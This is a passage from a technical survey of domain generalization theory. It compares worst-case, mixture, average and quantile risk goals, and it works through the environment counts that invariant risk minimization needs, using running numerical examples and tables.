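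## How the two goals differ, and the goals between them

Three papers, by Ben-David and Urner, by Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, and by Pagnoni and colleagues, study a learner that has unlabelled data from one target domain. Ahuja and colleagues contrast these papers with their own setting, where the learner has labelled data from several training environments and no data from the target. The adaptation guarantees apply to a specific target, while Ahuja and colleagues' guarantees, for linear and polynomial models, hold in the worst case over all unseen environments that satisfy the invariance condition. Ahuja and colleagues also say they consider a larger family of shifts. That is correct relative to these three papers, which study covariate shift, but the standard adaptation bound doesn't assume covariate shift either.

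| | Worst case over a family | One known target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the guarantee holds | Every environment in E_all | The target T |
| Data | Labels from several training environments | Labels from the source, inputs from T |
| What the data can test | Whether the training environments share a rule | Whether inputs from T differ from source inputs |
| What they cannot test | Whether the new environment belongs to E_all | How labels depend on inputs in T |
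| Best predictor for squared error | The invariant predictor, if the family is broad enough | The mean of Y given all of X in T |

In the min-max problem, the learner chooses f before knowing the environment. A learner with complete knowledge of the target chooses f afterwards, and its risk on the hardest target is

max over e in E_all of [ min over f of R_e(f) ]

This number cannot exceed the min-max value, because a learner who knows the environment can still use the min-max predictor. Under the two assumptions of Proposition 1, the two values are equal. In the environment q, where the representation is sufficient, even a learner who knows everything about q has risk ξ². Knowing the target therefore does not improve the worst case, but it can lower the risk in other environments, by up to the invariant predictor's regret there.

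Under covariate shift, the two goals have the same solution because the mean of Y given X is the best predictor in every environment. The goals conflict when P(Y | X) changes, or when the learner's class of predictors does not contain this conditional mean.

### Two versions of the running example

In the running example, where X2 = a·Y + η, a learner who knows the equations can estimate a from unlabelled target data. When a = −1, the learner can reach a risk of 0.5, half that of the invariant predictor. With only 200 unlabelled inputs, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1, and the risk exceeds 0.5 by about 0.0025 on average.

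A small change to the example removes this advantage. Keep Y = X1 + ε, but let

X2 = a·ε + η

X2 now shares the hidden cause ε with the label, as a confounded background does. X1 and X2 are independent, and X2 is normal with mean 0 and variance a² + 1, so the sign of a has no effect on the inputs. The risk of a linear predictor is

R_a(b1, b2) = (1 − b1)² + (1 − a·b2)² + b2²

| Predictor | Risk at a = 1 | Risk at a = −1 | Larger of the two |
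|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5), best for a = 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (1, −0.5), best for a = −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Someone who knew a could still reach a risk of 1/(1 + a²). But unlabelled data look the same for a = 1 and a = −1, no matter how much there is, so the learner has no basis for using different predictors for the two targets.

No predictor, linear or not, has a risk below 1 in both targets, because none has an average risk below 1 across the two. The average weights the targets equally, and both have the same input distribution, so the two values of a are equally likely at any given input and the effects of X2 cancel. The mean of Y given the inputs is then X1. Predicting X1 gives an average risk of 1, and no other predictor has a lower average.

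Unlabelled data still reveal the size of a. Suppose a learner has seen a = 1 and a = 2 in training and finds that X2 has variance 10 in the target. Then a is either 3 or −3. If the learner assumes a is still positive, it uses the weights (1, 0.3), which have a risk of 0.1 if a is 3 and 3.7 if a is −3.

A few target labels would be enough to estimate the sign of a. The product (Y − X1)·X2 has mean a, so the learner can average it over the labelled target examples and check whether the result is positive. When a is 1 or −1, the average over ten examples has the wrong sign only about once in 200 attempts.

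### Mixtures of the training environments

Covering every mixture of the training environments is a more modest goal than covering a broad family. A mixture draws each example from training environment g with some probability w_g. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the worst-case risk over all such mixtures. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts this with ERM, which favours the environments that supply most of the data.

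There are infinitely many mixtures, but the learner only needs to consider the training environments. The risk in a mixture is the weighted average w_1·R_1(f) + … + w_G·R_G(f), which cannot exceed the largest of the G risks. The goal is therefore equivalent to minimising the largest risk in any single training environment, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) states. This is the robust optimization that returned (0.5, 0.5) for a = 1 and a = 2.

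The guarantee needs no invariance condition. It covers, for example, a new clinic where 30% of the patients resemble those of one training hospital and 70% resemble those of another. The learner can estimate all G risks from held-out data, so the main untested assumption is that the new environment is a blend of the training environments.

The mixtures also depend on how people define the groups. In the example with shape and colour, suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Every mixture has a match rate between 80% and 90%, so the colour classifier errs at most 20% of the time and outperforms shape, which errs 25% of the time. If someone instead groups the examples by whether colour matches the label, the mixtures include every match rate from 0% to 100%. The worst-case error is then 100% for colour and still 25% for shape, so group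 DRO chooses shape. But to define these groups, someone must already know that colour is the spurious feature.

### Average and high-quantile risk

Another option is to assume that the training environments and all future ones are independent draws from one distribution Π over environments. The learner can then minimise the average risk:

min over f of E_{e ~ Π}[ R_e(f) ]

Blanchard and colleagues introduced domain generalization in this form in 2011. For a predictor that takes only X as input, the average risk equals the risk on a single population that pools all the environments. ERM is therefore a natural method for this goal if the learner has enough environments.

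Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that a low average can hide failures in many environments, while the worst case may be too unlikely to matter. They propose minimising a quantile of the risk. For a level q between 0 and 1, the goal is

min over f of [ smallest t such that R_e(f) ≤ t with probability at least q ]

where the probability is over environments drawn from Π. At q = 0.9 the learner wants a limit t that holds in at least 90% of environments. Setting q = 1 gives the worst case, except that it ignores environments with probability zero. Setting q = 0.5 gives the median, and this is equivalent to the average-risk goal if the mean and the median risk coincide for every predictor.

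The confounded version of the running example shows how much the solutions can differ. Suppose a = 1 in 95% of hospitals and a = −1 in the other 5%.

| Goal | Best weights | Risk at a = 1 | Risk at a = −1 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | (1, 0.45) | 0.505 | 2.305 | 0.595 |
| 90% quantile | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Known target, a = −1 | (1, −0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

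The solution to the quantile goal does not depend on how high the risk is at the 5% of hospitals where a = −1. It would be the same if their risk were 250 instead of 2.5. In finance this quantile is called value at risk, and a common alternative is the superquantile, the average over the worst 10% of cases. Here, minimizing the superquantile gives (1, 0) again. For any positive weight on X2, half of the worst 10% of hospitals have a = 1 and half have a = −1, and their average risk is lowest when that weight is zero.

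#### Estimating a quantile from few environments

In practice the learner has one estimated risk per training environment, and there are often only a few. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to these risks and minimise its q-quantile. The distribution has a tail beyond the largest training risk, so the method allows for future environments worse than any in training. If the fitted distribution is normal, the objective is the mean of the training risks plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple is 0 at q = 0.5 and 2.33 at q = 0.99, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1.

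At very high q, the method therefore favors predictors with equal risk in all training environments. In the original running example, ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) has risks of 0.56 at a = 1 and 0.24 at a = 2, while the invariant predictor has a risk of 1 in both. The normal version still ranks the invariant predictor higher once q exceeds about 0.996. Since ERM's predictor is better in both training environments, this ranking makes sense only if differences between training risks suggest that risk will also vary in future environments.

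Eastwood and colleagues prove that, as q approaches 1, the method recovers the causal predictor in a linear model under certain conditions, mainly that the causal predictor has strictly lower risk than any other predictor whose risk is equal in all training environments. Two environments are not enough to meet this condition in the running example, because (0.5, 0.5) has a risk of 0.5 at both a = 1 and a = 2. A third value of a would be enough, because the risk is a quadratic function of a, and a quadratic that takes the same value at three points is constant, which requires b2 = 0.

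Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. Compared with ERM, training at q = 0.9 lowered the 90% quantile of the test risks from 2.73 to 1.81, and training at q = 0.99 lowered the largest test risk from 5.25 to 3.55. Group DRO's largest test risk was 5.54. The average risk also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98 at q = 0.9, although the method does not aim to lower it. They suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may be harder than the training ones, in which case the assumption of a single Π fails in this test.

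### When information about the new environment helps

The original version of domain generalization, formulated in 2011 and developed in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning (2017)*, gives the predictor an unlabelled sample from the test domain as well as X. The hypothesis is that a domain's input distribution contains information about its labelling rule. The motivating application was flow cytometry, where a machine measures thousands of blood cells per patient and the task is to identify, for example, the lymphocytes. Each patient is a domain, and the learner has all of a new patient's measurements but no labels.

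*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach, called marginal transfer learning, between domain adaptation and domain generalization. The learner trains one function that takes both the input and the domain's input distribution, and does not retrain it for each new domain. The paper also places test-time adaptation, which often fine-tunes a model on unlabelled test data, between the two.

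In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask how much such information helps. They compare the lowest average error attainable with X alone, with X and metadata M about the domain, and with X and full knowledge of the domain. M can be the input distribution, a text description or a person's age. More information never raises the lowest attainable error. Full knowledge is the standard for adaptation with several sources, where the training data are the same but the predictor is evaluated on one fixed target domain instead of a random one.

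Both versions of the running example fit this scheme, with squared error in place of the error rate. Let a be 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Lowest average risk using | X2 = a·Y + η | X2 = a·ε + η |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 |
| X and the domain's input distribution | 0.5 | 1 |
| X and the value of a | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For classification, Zhu and colleagues bound the gain from metadata by comparing the best classifier that uses metadata (the informed classifier) with the best one that doesn't (the pooled classifier). The gain is at most the probability that the two disagree. The lower bound uses the margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given X and M. The gain is at least the average margin over all inputs, where the margin counts as zero if the classifiers agree.

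For example, suppose that two equally large groups of people read the same sentences and label them as offensive or harmless. On 30% of the sentences, 80% of one group say "offensive" and 80% of the other say "harmless". The pooled classifier is wrong 50% of the time on these sentences and the informed classifier 20% of the time, so knowing the group lowers the overall error by 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09. The lower bound is also 0.09, since the classifiers disagree in 15% of cases with a margin of 0.6. If most people in both groups chose the same label for every sentence, 80% in one group and 60% in the other, the best label would not depend on the group and the metadata would not lower the error.

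Zhu and colleagues use the term posterior drift for problems where the best label often depends on M and the margin is never small. The gain is then at least half the smallest margin times the probability that two random values of M, for the same input, have different best labels. When one classifier is best in every domain, which they believe is true of most image benchmarks, metadata can help only by making up for a model that is too simple.

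Their experiments show gains in the direction the theory predicts. On Amazon reviews from 1,334 new reviewers, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised the accuracy of predicted star ratings from 72.2% to 73.4%. For pictures in four artistic styles, a description of the style raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small image model, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. The largest gain was in a sentiment data set with about 40% disagreement between annotators, where adding annotators' demographic profiles raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Accuracy that high would require people with similar profiles to give nearly identical ratings on a five-point scale. Another method that used the same profiles reached only 54.2%, so the 90.5% result needs replication.

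*Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled target inputs to combine classifiers trained on different sources, without changing the classifiers. The method summarises the visual style of each source, finds the sources whose style is closest to the target's, and averages their classifiers' outputs, giving closer sources more weight. The guarantee assumes that the difference between two domains' prediction rules is at most a constant times the distance between their styles. The confounded example violates any such assumption, because the distance between the inputs at a = 1 and a = −1 is zero but the prediction rules differ.

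Even when the assumption holds, the method needs sources close to the target. The error bound of Jiang and colleagues includes the term (K/E)^(1/m), where E is the number of available sources, K is the number the method uses, and m is the number of dimensions along which styles vary. If K is fixed, halving this term requires twice as many available sources when m = 1 and 32 times as many when m = 5.

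### How many random environments are enough

A quantile goal fixes the share of environments where risk must stay within a limit, and minimises that limit. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) instead fix an error limit τ and ask how many random environments a learner must see before its classifier's error exceeds τ in at most a small share of new ones. Their only assumption about how the environments relate is that at least one classifier in the learner's class H has an error below τ, by some margin, in every environment.

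Their algorithm picks the classifier whose largest error in any training environment is smallest. This is also robust optimization, but the training environments are now a random sample of the future ones, so a classifier that often fails is likely to fail in training too. ERM can select a bad classifier even with unlimited data. If one classifier has 30% error everywhere and another has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest, ERM selects the second because its average error is 25%.

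The shape and colour example is small enough that we can calculate how many training environments are enough. H contains shape, colour and their negations, and shape has 25% error everywhere. Suppose the limit is 30% and the learner knows each classifier's error in every training environment. The algorithm never returns a classifier with more than 25% error in any training environment. A classifier that exceeds the limit in more than 5% of all environments has a probability below 0.95^n of staying within it in n random ones. There are three classifiers other than shape, so the probability that any such classifier stays within the limit in all n is below 3·0.95^n, which falls under 5% at n = 80. Checking one fixed classifier to the same standard takes 59 environments without a failure.

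For large classes, counting classifiers is too crude, so Dwork and colleagues define the domain shattering dimension. H shatters a set of environments if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier has error below τ minus the margin throughout one part and above τ throughout the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters. In the example, H shatters a pair of environments where colour has errors of 10% and 90%:

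| Classifier | Error where colour matches | Error where colour is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 25% | 25% |
| Colour | 10% | 90% |
| Negation of colour | 90% | 10% |
| Negation of shape | 75% | 75% |

With a margin of, say, 4 points, all four combinations of success and failure occur, so the dimension is at least 2. It cannot be 3, because that would take eight classifiers.

If the dimension is D, then after n random environments the share of new environments where the algorithm's classifier exceeds τ is at most of order

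( D·log²n + log(1/δ) ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general, although it uses a slightly stricter error limit and may need a few extra environments in the family. D is at most of order v·log(1/margin), where v is the VC dimension of H. Any class that is learnable from a single distribution is therefore learnable in this sense too. If all environments are similar enough, in a measure related to the divergence used in adaptation, D is at most 1.

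They leave open whether a learner would need fewer training environments if it could adjust its classifier using unlabelled data from each new environment. It would not in the confounded example, because the unlabelled data don't reveal the sign of a, but that example doesn't settle the general question.

### A guarantee with no assumed link to the target

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) makes no assumptions about how the target relates to the sources. Its motivating case is a diagnostic tool developed at large medical centres for use in rural areas, where a remote clinic may not resemble a random draw from the hospitals that supply the data. Without such assumptions, no method can guarantee a low error at the clinic. If all the observed hospitals are identical and the clinic is very different, the data contain no information about the clinic.

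Their guarantee is relative to what the sources can rule out. Suppose there are k sources, and some classifier in a class F has error at most α in all of them. For a slightly higher limit β, the benchmark set contains every classifier in F with error at most β in all k sources. The learner must return a classifier f that satisfies, for every possible target,

error of f in the target ≤ largest target error in the benchmark set + ε

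With probability at least 1 − δ, this must hold for all targets at once. Any member of the benchmark set meets the requirement, so the learner only has to find one.

In the shape and colour example, let β = 0.3 and let colour have 10% error in every source. Both shape and colour are then in the benchmark set. For a target where colour is reversed, the guarantee is 90% error, which is useless. Adding a source where colour has 40% error removes colour from the set, and the guarantee for the same target falls to 25%. But if shape is reversed in the target instead, the guarantee is 75%. The sources can eliminate a spurious feature only if it fails in at least one of them, and the remaining features may still fail in the target.

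#### Why the strict version needs data from every source

Let d be the VC dimension of F. In the worst case over such classes, with β below 1/4, Dwork and colleagues show that the number of labelled source examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

β/(β − α)² · k · ( d + log(1/δ) )

The factor k comes from an example with k hospitals and k·M + 1 diagnostic tests. One test has error α in every hospital. Each of the others has error α in all hospitals but one, where its error is slightly above β. Each hospital is the exception for M of these tests, and only data from that hospital can rule them out, so the learner needs enough examples from all k. In the target, the test results are independent coin tosses and the label equals the result of the good test, so every other test is wrong half the time. The learner has to identify the good test exactly, even though the benchmark set has zero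 error in this target.

Doing well in the k sources alone is easier. Earlier work on learning from several distributions showed that it takes only about k + d examples. In the hospital example, the tests err independently, so a majority vote over many of them is almost always right in every source, but the same vote is barely better than guessing in the target.

#### Allowing a few failures

The requirement becomes much cheaper if the benchmark set also includes classifiers that exceed β in up to a share γ of the sources. For γ of at least 1/k, the factor k becomes 1/γ:

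β/(β − α)² · (1/γ) · ( d + log(1/δ) )

For a constant γ, the number of examples needed is of order d regardless of the number of sources, because a classifier that fails in more than a share γ of hospitals has a probability above γ of failing in a random one. One of the two algorithms repeatedly picks a random hospital, draws a small batch of patients and records which classifiers have an error above (α + β)/2 in that batch. It returns the classifier with the fewest such failures. These results cover only the number of examples, not the computing time needed to compare all the classifiers in F.

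The reduction depends on having many sources. Replacing k = 1,000 with 1/γ = 100 lowers the requirement roughly tenfold. With 50 hospitals, a 1% allowance permits no failures, so the requirement stays the same.

The larger benchmark set also weakens the guarantee. Suppose predicting from colour gives 10% error in 99 hospitals and 90% in the hundredth. The strict benchmark set excludes colour, but the relaxed set, which allows one failure, includes it. This raises the guaranteed error bound from 25% to 90% for a target where colour is reversed. Dwork and colleagues suggest the relaxed version for cases where some sources may be anomalous. However, an odd hospital can be the only evidence that a feature is spurious, and error rates alone do not distinguish that case from an anomaly.

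#### A few labels from the target

One might expect some labelled target examples to reduce the need for source data. In the worst case they don't. Dwork and colleagues prove that the lower bounds on source examples persist, up to constant factors, until the number of labelled target examples reaches the order of

( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

At that point the learner can train on target data alone. If some predictor in the benchmark set has zero error in the target, this takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε target examples.

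In the hospital example, each labelled target example rules out about half of the remaining wrong tests, so ten labels reduce 2^100 tests to about 2^90. The number of source examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of remaining tests, so it falls by only about a tenth. In the confounded running example, ten labels were enough because only the sign of a was unknown. Target labels are most useful when other assumptions have already reduced the choice to a few candidates.

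#### Back to random environments

The relaxed version also improves the 2025 result. When the k sources are random draws from Π, Dwork and colleagues prove that, for every classifier in the relaxed benchmark set, the share of new environments where its error exceeds β by more than a chosen margin is at most γ plus a term that shrinks as k grows. With the error limits and γ held constant, the total number of labelled examples is of order d. The earlier algorithm, which estimates every classifier's error in every environment, uses of order k·d. A learner therefore needs only a few examples from each hospital, but the number of environments must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, so more patients from each hospital cannot make up for too few hospitals.

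## Linear predictors: how many training environments are enough

To study the number of environments separately from the amount of data, theorists usually assume the learner has unlimited data from each training environment and so knows its distribution exactly. They then ask how many training environments are needed for a rule that is invariant across all of them to also be invariant across E_all. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, call this number the environment complexity of a learning algorithm. For IRM and linear predictors, the known answers grow with the number of features or spurious dimensions.

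### IRM and its gradient form

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ and a final layer w, and solves

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to: w minimises R_e(w′∘Φ) over all w′, for every training environment e

Under this constraint, retraining the final layer on any one training environment would not improve its predictions in that environment. In the running example, a representation that keeps only X1 satisfies the constraint, because the best weight on X1 is 1 for every a. Keeping both features violates the constraint, because the best weights are (0.5, 0.5) at a = 1 and (0.2, 0.4) at a = 2.

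IRM is hard to solve directly because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty on the gradient of the risk, which changes smoothly with the representation (X1, c·X2) as c varies. Penalising the squared distance between w and the best final layer in each environment works badly for this representation. The best weight on the second entry is a/((1 + a²)·c), which grows without limit as c shrinks towards 0, even though c = 0 gives exactly the right representation.

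They also fix the final layer. Doubling Φ and halving w leaves the predictor unchanged, so one can set w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

With λ = 0 this is ERM, and as λ grows the penalty approaches a strict constraint. For squared error, the derivative is 2·E_e[ Φ(X)·(Φ(X) − Y) ]. ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) has a derivative of −0.48 at a = 1, where multiplying its output by 1.25 would lower the risk, and +0.48 at a = 2, where the best multiplier is about 0.89. Averaged over the two environments, the risk plus penalty of ERM's predictor is 0.4 + 0.23·λ. The invariant predictor (1, 0) has a risk of 1 and no penalty, so its IRMv1 objective is lower only when λ exceeds about 2.6.

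For a linear predictor with weights v, the strict constraint is

v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every training environment e

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v satisfies this equation exactly when v can be written as a linear representation, with any number of outputs, followed by a linear final layer that is optimal in every training environment. Fixing the final layer to a single number therefore does not change the set of linear solutions.

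### A false solution in the running example

For (b1, b2) in the running example, the constraint is a quadratic equation in a:

2·b2²·a² + 2·b2·(b1 − 1)·a + (b1² + b2² − b1) = 0

For any fixed a, the equation's solutions form an ellipse in the plane of b1 and b2. Subtracting the equation for a = 1 from the equation for a = 2 leaves b2·(b1 + 3·b2 − 1) = 0, and the two ellipses share three points.

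| Solution | Risk at a = 1 | Risk at a = 2 | Average training risk | Risk at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), invariant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0), always predicts 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5), false | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

IRM rules out the zero predictor because its training risk is higher. The false solution has the same training risk as the invariant predictor when the two environments have equal weight. If the environment a = 2 has more weight, IRM selects the false solution, whose risk at a = −1 is more than twice that of ERM's predictor.

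The same tie occurs for any two training values a1 and a2 that do not add up to zero, not just 1 and 2. There is exactly one false solution, with b2 = (a1 + a2)/(1 + a1² + a2²) and b1 = 1 − (a1 + a2)·b2, and its average training risk is always 1. If a1 = −a2, there is no false solution.

Any third value of a removes the false solution. For (−0.5, 0.5), the left side of the quadratic equals (a − 1)(a − 2)/2, which is zero only in the two training environments. More generally, if a quadratic in a is zero at three different values, all its coefficients are zero, so b2 = 0 and b1 is either 0 or 1. Any three different environments are therefore enough here.

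A nonlinear final layer would not rule out the false predictor. All the variables are normal, so the mean of Y given the false predictor's output equals that output in both training environments, as the invariance condition requires. The variance of Y around that mean is 1.5 at a = 1 and 0.5 at a = 2, so a method that also compared variances could reject the false predictor with two environments, but IRM compares only means.

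### The theorem for scrambled features

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result for a linear model in which the learner need not observe the causal features directly:

Y = γ·Z1 + ε
X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 holds the causal features and is independent of the noise ε, which has mean zero. Z2 holds the other features, which may correlate with Z1 and ε in any way. The learner sees only X, a vector of n numbers that the matrix S produces from Z1 and Z2. For instance, each pixel of a photograph might mix shape with background. The only requirement on S is that some linear map recovers Z1 from X. Some weight vector v* then satisfies v*·X = γ·Z1, and v* is the invariant predictor.

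The training environments must also differ enough. Write Σ_e for the matrix E_e[XXᵀ]. The environments are in *linear general position of degree r* if there are more than n − r + n/r of them and, for every nonzero vector x, the vectors

Σ_e·x − E_e[X·ε], one for each training environment,

span more than n − r dimensions. The theorem concerns a representation Φ of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of X. If the environments are in linear general position of degree r and Φ has the same optimal final layer in all of them, the resulting predictor is v*, so it is invariant in every environment of the family.

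The proof is short. Let v be the predictor that Φ and its final layer produce. The final layer satisfies the least-squares equations in each training environment. Substituting Y = v*·X + ε turns them into

Φ·q_e = 0, where q_e = Σ_e·(v − v*) − E_e[X·ε]

The q_e all lie in the subspace of vectors that a matrix of rank r sends to zero, which has dimension n − r. If v differed from v*, general position with x = v − v* would make the q_e span more than n − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so v must equal v*.

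The number n − r + n/r comes from counting equations. The vector x has n free coordinates. Confining m vectors to n − r dimensions takes r·(m − n + r) equations, and once these outnumber the coordinates, no x satisfies them except by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for any fixed values of E_e[X·ε], such coincidences occur only for a set of matrices Σ_e with measure zero, provided there are enough environments. For 100 observed features, the counts are:

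| Rank r of the representation | n − r + n/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 50 | 52 | 53 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |

A representation of higher rank discards less, so it needs fewer environments. However, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) points out that nothing in IRM's objective favours a high rank. The theorem gives the consequences of having such a representation, but does not guarantee that solving IRM will produce one. In the running example, rank could not separate the true solution from the false one, because with a = 1 and a = 2, both solutions allow a representation of rank 1 and no higher.

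The theorem does not cover the running example. At x = (1, 0), the vector Σ_a·x − E_a[X·ε] is (1, a) − (0, a) = (1, 0) for every a, so the vectors span only one dimension however many environments there are, and degree 1 requires two. This does not contradict the measure-zero result, which lets the matrices Σ_e vary freely, whereas here a single number a determines them. The failure is harmless because x = (1, 0) corresponds to the predictor (2, 0), which violates the IRM constraint anyway. General position is sufficient for IRM to succeed but not necessary. The condition could hold here if the variance of X1 also differed between environments. Ahuja and colleagues use a stricter numerical version of the degree-1 condition in their finite-sample results, and it fails in the running example for the same reason.

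Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in such problems only the causal representation can match the conditional means of two different environments.

### Environments against spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues count spurious dimensions instead of observed features. In their classification model, the label is 1 or −1, and both kinds of feature are normal given the label:

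z_c has mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment
z_e has mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which depend on the environment

The learner sees an invertible linear mixture of the two. Let d_s be the number of spurious dimensions, which is the length of z_e, and E the number of training environments. The theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_s and the means and variances meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero final layer ignores z_e.
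- If E ≤ d_s and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some linear representation satisfies the constraint, uses z_e, and has lower training risk than the best invariant predictor.

The second part rests on constructing a combination of spurious features that has the same best coefficient in every training environment. The best coefficient for separating two normal distributions with means m and −m and equal variance s² is 2m/s², so it is the same whenever the combination's mean is proportional to its variance across those environments. Finding such a combination means solving E linear equations in d_s unknowns, which is always possible when E ≤ d_s and the means are linearly independent.

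For example, two spurious features might have means (1, 0) and variance 1 given y = 1 in one environment, and means (1, 1) and variance 2 in the other. Their sum has mean 1 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 4 in the second, so its best coefficient is 1 in both. If a single invariant feature has mean 0.5 and variance 1, a classifier using only that feature errs 31% of the time. Adding the sum of the spurious features lowers the error to 19% in the first training environment and 13% in the second, and IRM will select this classifier over the invariant one. If the second environment's spurious means change sign, the classifier that uses the sum errs 75% of the time.

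Even a classifier that ignores the invariant feature can beat the invariant classifier in the training environments. In this example, a classifier that uses only the sum errs 24% and 16% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when E ≤ d_s, a purely spurious classifier that satisfies the constraint beats the invariant one in every training environment where the spurious signal is strong enough.

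#### One more environment than the theorem states

The first part of the theorem appears to be off by one. Its proof assumes that a ratio built from the means and variances differs between at least two environments. With exactly d_s + 1 environments and means in general position, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which makes the ratio the same in every environment, so the assumption cannot hold.

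A small example shows that this matters. Suppose the invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1. The single spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second. The combination 3·z_c + z_e then has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first environment, and mean 6 and variance 12 in the second. Its best coefficient is 1 in both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint even though E = 2 exceeds d_s = 1. Its error rate is 6% in the first environment and 4% in the second, compared with 16% for the invariant feature alone. If the spurious mean in the second environment changes from 3 to −3, the combination's error rate there rises to 50%.

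With d_s + 2 environments the conclusion does hold for almost all means and variances. If the two labels are equally common, a predictor with weights p on the spurious features can satisfy the constraint only if

|p|²·σ_e² − 2·p·μ_e

is the same in every training environment. Unless p = 0, this places all the points (σ_e², μ_e) on one hyperplane in d_s + 1 dimensions. Any d_s + 1 points lie on such a hyperplane, but d_s + 2 points almost never do. The running example follows the same pattern, with one spurious dimension and three environments. If the variance σ_e² is the same everywhere, d_s + 1 environments are enough.

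The correction hardly changes Rosenfeld and colleagues' practical conclusion that IRM needs about as many environments as there are spurious dimensions. In their simulation with six spurious dimensions, IRM did about as well as ERM when there were up to six environments, but with more environments it did far better under reversed correlations. This result is consistent with the higher threshold, because at seven environments a false solution may or may not exist, and an optimiser can easily fail to find an isolated one.

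For 10 invariant and 90 spurious dimensions, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires 101 environments for a representation of rank 10. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 91 as stated and 92 as corrected. Only the first theorem's requirement grows with the number of coordinates in the data, so the difference is larger for data such as photographs, which have many more pixels than underlying features.

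### When more environments do not help

In some problems, IRMv1 fails no matter how many environments the learner sees. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces coloured MNIST to two binary features. The label Y is 1 or −1. X1 (the digit) differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment, and X2 (the colour) differs from Y with probability β. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The best invariant predictor is 0.8·X1.

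The scalar constraint behind IRMv1 also allows a predictor that outputs 0.956 when both features are 1 and 0.294 when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1. Reversing the signs of both features reverses the sign of the output. This predictor has the lowest training loss of all those that satisfy the constraint, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. The table gives the losses, which Kamath and colleagues define as half the squared error.

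| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Invariant, 0.8·X1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The paper reports 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but the predictions it lists give 0.30.) IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does and performs worse when the colours reverse. Raising λ makes this worse because the minimiser moves steadily from ERM's predictor towards the bad one.

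Adding more environments does not remove this solution, because the constraint is linear in β. Such an equation holds at every value of β if it holds at two, so the predictor satisfies the scalar constraint in every environment of the family, including β = 0.9. In the running example, the constraint was quadratic in a, and a third environment was enough. Adding environments with different values of β can still change which solution has the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues find that the scalar version selects 0.8·X1 only if the average training β is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

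This time a nonlinear final layer does help. When both features are 1, the mean label is 0.946 at β = 0.2, 0.929 at β = 0.25 and 0 at β = 0.9, while the bad predictor outputs 0.956 in all three cases. If the final layer could adjust each output value separately, the optimal layer would therefore differ between the two training environments. Only 0.8·X1 and the zero predictor satisfy the original IRM constraint, which allows any final layer, and any two different values of β are enough to rule out all others. The linear theorem does not cover this case because randomly flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise.

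#### Choosing between two invariant predictors

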